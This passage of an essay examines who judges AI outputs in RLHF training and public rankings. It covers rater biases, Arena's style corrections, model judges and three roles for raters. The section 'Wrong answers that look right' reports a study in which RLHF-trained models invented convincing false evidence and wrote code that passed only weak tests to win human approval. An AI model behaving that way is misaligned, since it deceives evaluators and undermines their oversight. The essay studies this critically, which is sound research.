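Studies of real preference data seldom separate skilled raters from unskilled ones, but they show what ordinary paid raters reward. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models of that time. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and another marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while false statements and details that didn't match the material in the request lowered it much less.

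The crowd workers were paying attention. The researchers planted some texts that answered a different request, and the workers scored these below the text shown beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the planted texts as containing more false statements, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. They may have formed a low opinion of the whole text and then found errors to support it, much as a reader who recognises machine writing may find reasons to give it a low score.

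Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make the models sound confident or cautious, and checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. The crowd workers missed many of the false statements, especially when the text sounded confident. The workers thought the cautious texts contained more false statements than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

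Ratings of how confident a text sounded had a correlation of 0.68 with its overall score. This doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may also sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than the other models at the same level of quality. We would expect this if raters reward confidence, but Llama 2 is only one model and differed from the others in many ways. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested six reward models and found that they favoured wordy, cold and confident styles.

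### Familiar text

Raters also seem to prefer text that is typical of what people write. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured an answer's typicality by the probability assigned to it by a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The paper used 6,874 pairs of answers from the public HelpSteer dataset in which raters had given both answers the same score for correctness. The more typical answer tended to get a higher score for helpfulness. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

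A preference for typical text is partly sensible. When two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may be clearer, and unusual text is often bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of models as judges of writing, cites research in which making a model choose less probable words increased incoherence more than novelty.

It causes trouble when many different texts would be equally good, as with jokes and stories. *Verbalized Sampling* models the raters' preference as a bonus of α times the logarithm of the text's probability under the base model. In the ideal solution for RLHF, this raises each text's original probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose a model opens a story in one way 60% of the time and in an equally good way 40% of the time. If the power is 3, training will change these figures to 77% and 23%. (The paper's own estimates of α can't go straight into the formula,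 because they use the average probability per word or part of a word rather than that of the whole text.)

An extreme version of this is mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving nearly the same answer. The paper's example is a model that tells the same coffee joke, a pun on "mugged", five times. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites separate evidence that a model's answers stay varied when developers train it on example answers but become less varied when they train it on preferences.

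The trained model keeps some of its variety. In Zhang and Yu's experiments, asking for five answers with their probabilities, instead of just one, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. But most users won't know to ask this way, so they will mostly see the typical answers.

### "Delve" and other favourite words

Preferences for particular words are harder to demonstrate. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model complete 9,853 medical abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had further training that included human preferences. The further-trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4.

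The further training included more than preferences, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people like such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 90% of the participants from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because companies often recruit raters in the Global South. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

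This is weak evidence, because the true figure could easily be 50%. The same people and the same 30 pairs recur throughout the 4,039 choices, and the researchers' other analysis, which allows for this, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A simple test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it treats all the choices as independent.

The experiment also can't show whether raters like "delve", because Juzek and Ward excluded texts that used it or any of 20 other notorious words. People may have learned to dislike the best-known overused words. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward's earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), also found signs that people treat "delve" differently from other overused words.

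If the 52.4% preference is real, it would be enough to cause overuse. It corresponds to a reward difference of 0.10. With β at 0.1, a model that started out using the two styles equally often would end up using the wordier one 72% of the time.

A lack of skill is only one possible reason for such a preference. People skimming an abstract on an unfamiliar subject may take "underscore" as a sign of good science. But most of the overused words were already becoming more common before LLMs, and raters tend to be young, so they may like newer vocabulary. Some commentators have suggested that the words are common in the raters' own varieties of English, but follow-up research hasn't confirmed this.

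### Inconsistent raters

Answers that look like noise can also shift the average in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Some gave very different scores to requests that meant the same thing. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

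The scale could explain part of this. If most of the requests were clearly harmful, careful raters would give scores near 100, while people answering at random would average about 50. The consistent raters may also have been wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model. A company couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because raters' backgrounds, politics and personalities barely predicted their consistency.

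Some of these people may have had no opinion. In another dataset, one rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. General readers who have to choose between two stories could similarly have no real preference. Their choices add only noise if they choose at random, but add up to a bias if many of them choose whichever story was easier to read.

### Wrong answers that look right

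In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. They used two small models, both now far out of date. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program. The 35 people who judged the answers were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs and could run them. The table shows how often they approved an output that was wrong:

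| Task | What training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval by people who had judged similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programs, which are relative increases of 59% and 62%. The paper's summary reports the point increases as percentages. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

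After RLHF, the model that answered reading questions made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as quotations full of statistics. The coding model's programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people wrote for them. The people who judged the reading answers included writers and editors, so being good with words evidently didn't protect everyone from believing a false argument when they had three minutes to judge it. But Wen and colleagues didn't compare people with different levels of skill.

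In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported major bugs in the code behind these results. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially likely to exploit flaws in the reward, and may account for much of the reported effect. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. The figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The Bradley–Terry formula still implies that training will favour whatever raters reward, including a false air of authority, but it can't show how often models learn to hide mistakes.

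### Rewards from other sources

Developers now train models on more than human preferences, so raters' weaknesses may matter less than they once did. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Some rewards come from automatic checks that don't depend on anyone's taste. A program can run tests on code or compare the answer to a maths problem with the correct one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, although the doubts about their code may apply here too. In prose, software could check that a letter to a patient gives the prescribed dose or that a quotation appears in its source, but not whether the passage about Kessler's is better than the one about the heart of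 the community.

Written criteria can cover more of what makes prose good. A developer might ask raters whether a story's ending explains something the reader already knows. Unskilled raters could often answer this more easily than they could judge which of two stories is better. But someone has to think of the question first, and a list of faults will always be incomplete. In the MFA experiment, clichés and two other measures of style accounted for only about a quarter of the trained writers' penalty. Penalising those faults would leave most of the problem unsolved, and it might teach a model to avoid similes instead of writing better ones.

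Developers can also use another model as the judge. It doesn't get tired, and they can reduce noise by asking it about the same pair many times. Bias is a bigger problem than noise. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests model judges for biases such as favouring longer answers or answers in a particular position. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites one study in which a model judge preferred typical AI style to the less predictable style of human creative writing. It also cites research suggesting that models favour their own writing because they favour any text that is easy for them to predict.

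*Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds that training a base model further makes its own writing more predictable but hardly changes its taste as a judge. Any preference a model judge has for predictable prose may therefore come mostly from its earlier training on ordinary text, in which case better human raters wouldn't remove it. A company that replaced general readers with a model judge could still reward much the same prose.

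Developers can correct some biases once they know about them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding training pairs in which the answer with an unwanted feature loses. Retraining reward models on these pairs reduced their miscalibration, a measure of how far their preferences were off, by 6.9% on average. But a developer who shares the raters' liking for smooth prose may never notice the bias.

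## Who is asked to judge, in training and in public rankings

A developer that shares its raters' tastes needs judges from outside the company. One source is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. Arena has collected more than 5 million votes. The site tells voters that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained" and which models companies release.

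Like most reward models, the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into scores, but it gives each model one score instead of scoring each text. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters may reward an answer for being long or neatly laid out. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), tried to separate this from the rest of a model's score by adding a term to the formula:

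probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B + *w* × style difference)))

For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length. If one answer has 750 words and the other 250, the difference is 0.5. If *w* is 1 and the models are equally strong, the wordier model will then win 62% of the votes, and a ranking without the correction would put it 87 points ahead.

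The researchers estimated separate weights for length, headings, bold text and lists, and length mattered most. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025).

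The correction can remove too much, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as showing the steps of a calculation. It also doesn't adjust for smooth prose. The first hardware store passage has no headings, lists or emoji, so a vote for it would count in full even if the voter chose it only because it was smooth.

Having educated voters doesn't seem to solve the problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking by verified users, 88.6% of whom had a college degree. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Correcting for length, formatting and loading time moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users even tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. However, the longer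 answers may often have been more useful, and a degree in a subject like engineering doesn't train people to judge prose.

Companies also have a reason to please these voters. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with more models on the site tended to have higher top scores. Better companies may release more models, but a company that enters many versions and advertises the one that scores highest also benefits from luck.

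### Questions that sound expert

Since November 2025 LMArena has also published a ranking based only on expert questions. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model classifies each request by whether it looks like an expert's. About 5.5% of requests pass. Arena's help page attributes them to "expert contributors", but the label depends only on the wording of the request. One example, a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory, could come from an economist or from a student doing homework.

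The person who asks a question also votes on the answers, so selecting difficult questions should bring in more voters who know the subject. Scale Labs found some support for this. Of the questions lawyers asked about law, 50.7% were highly difficult, as were 61.2% of the questions medical professionals asked about medicine. The difference from other users was smaller for software engineers.

Expert questions separate the models more clearly. On these questions, the top 30 models' scores spanned 84 points, compared with 56 in random samples of the same number of votes. The wider range could come from less noise in the votes or from a stronger bias that the voters share.

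Some models have nearly equal scores in the general ranking but are far apart in the expert one. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a general score of 1460 and Grok 4.1 1465. On expert questions, Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440. By the site's formula, Claude would win about 65% of votes against Grok on expert questions, but slightly under half in the general ranking.

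In creative writing, a person's skill is hard to judge from the wording of their request. A novelist and someone who has never written a story might both ask for "a story about a hardware store closing down". About a quarter of all requests concern writing, literature or language. LMArena has a separate ranking for these, but the voters are still the people who made the requests, whatever their skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro led that ranking in late 2025.

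### A poll on GPT-4.5

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tested whether people on X could tell better writing from worse. He posted answers by GPT-4 and the new GPT-4.5 to five playful requests and asked people to choose between them blind. According to the Investing.com article *GPT-4.5*, the newer model won only the first contest, a joke mocking GPT-4, with 56% of the votes. It got 43% for a stand-up routine about OpenAI, and 35% or 36% each for an invented literary genre, a poem about a retired search engine, and the to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome.

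Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5 every time. TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 Reviewed* (2025) reports that he attributed his disagreement with casual voters to "high taste", since he had noticed sharper jokes and more sophisticated rhymes that they missed. Soon afterwards, in a post quoted in the review *On GPT-4.5*, he worried that informal tests like this were misleading, because the samples were small and people tend to find what they expect. Karpathy had posted the texts himself and expected the newer model to be better, so his preference wasn't a blind evaluation.

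The second reading fits the evidence better. The poll compared only five pairs of texts, however many people voted. If each model had an even chance of winning each contest, there would be a 19% chance of the older one winning at least four. The poll therefore shows which of these texts the voters liked, but it is only weak evidence of which model writes better.

The pairs may also have been poor tests of taste. A commenter on *On GPT-4.5* thought the two answers in a pair were usually very similar and bad in the same way. The reviewer agreed with the public on four of the five pairs, often because one bad text seemed slightly less awful than the other. But another commenter switched their preference from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 after looking more closely at other examples of GPT-4.5's writing. We would expect this if they had missed something at first, though a persuasive argument could also have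 changed their mind.

OpenAI's testers liked GPT-4.5 more than Karpathy's voters did. *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that the testers preferred it to GPT-4o for 57% to 63% of requests, depending on the type. In LMArena's November 2025 figures, which gave eight fields equal weight, the two models were almost level, with GPT-4.5 at 1438 and a ChatGPT version of GPT-4o at 1436. In the December data, both scored slightly lower on expert questions than they did overall, by 17 and 18 points. If GPT-4.5 had qualities that only experts notice, it should have done better than GPT-4o there. But expert questions lean towards mathematics and science, where few people vote based on prose rhythm.

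Older experiments give clearer evidence that voters can overlook factual errors. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd raters scored models trained to imitate ChatGPT highly for style, although the models' factual accuracy lagged. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

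### Professionals as graders

Some newer tests rely on specialists. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals grade models on tasks from a range of occupations. LMArena compared GDPval's order of models with its own expert ranking. The table adds LMArena's general ranking, with eight fields weighted equally, and shows the order of five models from 2024 and 2025 that appear in all three:

| Model | GDPval | LMArena, expert questions | LMArena, eight fields |
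|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| GPT-5 | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Grok 4 | 4th | 4th | 5th |
| GPT-4o | 5th | 5th | 4th |

The differences among the top three are small, and on expert questions GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too close to separate. General users put GPT-4o 22 points above Grok 4, but Grok 4 ranked higher in GDPval and on expert questions. Similarly, users liked OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o more than some expert testers did.

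Professional grading is expensive, so some tests put the expertise into written criteria instead. *Xpertbench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, has 1,346 tasks in 80 categories, including law, healthcare and the humanities, and scores answers with rubrics. Rubrics suit a legal memo better than a short story, because they can list the points a memo has to cover.

The choice of judges also affects how models rank on fiction. In the MFA experiment, general readers chose GPT-4o's and Claude's texts about equally often, while trained writers chose Claude's far more often.

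Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used specialists while building *HoWToBench*, a test of Chinese writing with 1,302 requests in 12 genres, from poetry to contracts. For each request, two experts separately picked the best of four texts, one by a person and three by models. They agreed 96.7% of the time. Both would often agree by chance, because the human text won about 89.5% of the time, and two people with that preference would make the same choice on about 80% of the requests. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.83, well above the 0.41 to 0.67 among the MFA writers.

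The choice was probably easier than in the MFA experiment. The human texts came from specialist writing websites and had passed a quality filter. The experts followed a shared guideline. They had master's degrees in the humanities, journalism and finance, and two years' experience in the LLM industry, so they may also have recognised machine text easily. They were skilled raters in a loose sense, but working novelists or speechwriters might choose differently.

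AI companies seldom make such details clear. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 showed "stronger aesthetic intuition and creativity" and was especially good at helping with writing. Its testers' preference rate of 57% to 63% is consistent with this claim but doesn't show whether a novelist would agree. OpenAI also had an interest in a favourable answer.

### Whose taste a model judge has

Companies can ask a model to judge instead of hiring people, but that leaves open where the model's preferences come from. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with two groups of people who rated answers by a Chinese model, Baichuan 2. One group was well-educated staff with several rounds of training in rating, and the other was drawn from the general public. On 209 pairs of answers, the two groups gave the same verdict (first better, second better or equal) 70% of the time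 and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 a separate set of 85 pairs, which they had picked mainly because the trained and external raters disagreed on them. GPT-4 agreed with the trained raters on 64% of these pairs and with the external raters on 44%, which suggests that its judgement was closer to that of trained people. But when two groups give different verdicts, a judge can match at most one of them, so neither percentage shows how often GPT-4 would agree with people on ordinary questions. The main part of the paper nevertheless compares the 64% with the 70% from the other set, which makes GPT-4 look worse than the external raters because its test was harder.

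These questions covered general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, so they say little about taste in prose. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

*HoWToBench* is a more recent comparison of models' writing that uses models as judges. For each request, one model first sets the weight of each quality, so plot might count for a lot in a story and nothing in a contract. Models then score qualities such as coherence, logic and richness of content from 1 to 10, using a good reference text for comparison. The method combines these scores with others for format and overall impression. Its ranking of ten models had a correlation of up to 0.93 with a ranking based on human judgements.

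That is a strong result for ranking models, but a judge can rank models well while misjudging many texts. Suppose a judge picks the better model's text 55% of the time. Over 1,302 requests, it will almost certainly rank the two models correctly, despite misjudging 45% of the pairs. Those mistakes matter much more in training, where the model learns from the score of each text.

The reference texts may also explain some of the success. Most are by human writers, and experts preferred them to three models' versions. A judge that compares each new text with one of these relies partly on the judgement of the people who wrote and chose them.

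Without this kind of help, model judges often share the weaknesses of general raters. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer et al. (2025) found that model judges prioritised style over factual accuracy and safety. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had judges score each quality separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This made model judges significantly better, particularly on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' judgements. A model may be able to identify a false statement but still overlook it when asked only which answer is better. A separate question about accuracy doesn't help crowd workers who don't know that the statement is false.

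### Three roles for a rater

So far, "better judge" has mostly meant someone who notices more. Whether a company should prefer such raters depends on what it wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters.

In the first, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. A good rater predicts what the designers would say, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Coyne places InstructGPT here because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Yan and colleagues' trained raters may have had a similar role. If so, GPT-4's agreement with them partly shows that its judgements matched the company's standards.

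In the second role, raters give evidence about something the designers don't know. To find out whether a medicine's dose is correct, the company should ask pharmacists, because they know. If a misleading answer fools most ordinary readers, asking more of them, or a more representative sample of the public, won't help.

Evaluations can also measure what people prefer. If a company wants to know whether its customers like a chatty tone, a linguist has no advantage over a customer. The company needs a sample that resembles its customers, and it should keep the percentages. If 57% choose one story and 43% the other, recording only the winner hides how divided they were.

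In the third role, raters have authority, meaning their choice counts because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They might decide whether a model should discuss a disputed election, a question on which reasonable people disagree. Three political scientists could know far more than the public and still have no right to decide for everyone. Coyne argues that a group's right to decide comes partly from being randomly chosen or representative, and that the company must also agree to be bound by the group's decision. Choosing only experts, or dismissing members who disagree with the designers, would remove the reason to obey the group.

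LMArena's voters don't fit neatly into any of the three roles. The designers don't choose them, and nobody tests their knowledge. They also aren't a representative sample of the public, because they chose to visit the site. Their votes are best treated as evidence of what the site's users like.

Who should judge prose depends on the question being asked. Coyne puts tone mainly under the first role, because there is no correct tone and a company has some right to decide how its product speaks, though it can still ask customers what they like. A chapter on RLHF from the publisher Manning gives customers' preferences more weight. It argues that style is valuable in itself and that a model that is only more fun to use still gives people something worthwhile.

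Coyne's argument seems weaker for a model that people use to write letters, articles and stories. Readers of those texts did not choose the model, and a few designers' taste could affect much of what they read. That would be a reason to give a wider group some say over style as well.

It is harder to decide who should judge whether a story is well written, because that depends on whether readers disagree through differences in skill or in taste. If practised readers can detect faults in a story, the company should ask them, as it would ask a pharmacist. But if readers just want different things, a novelist's vote shows only what novelists want. Most stories probably raise both kinds of question, so they suit Coyne's main recommendation, which is to collect judgements on separate qualities from different people. Skilled raters could say whether the narrator contradicts herself or the ending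 repeats the obvious, and a sample of likely readers could say whether they wanted to keep reading.

The company would still have to decide how much each answer should count. Coyne leaves this open and suggests treating it as another question for one of the three roles. For example, someone has to decide whether a gripping story with a clumsy ending should beat a dull but faultless one, and being able to spot the clumsy ending doesn't by itself give someone the right to make that decision.
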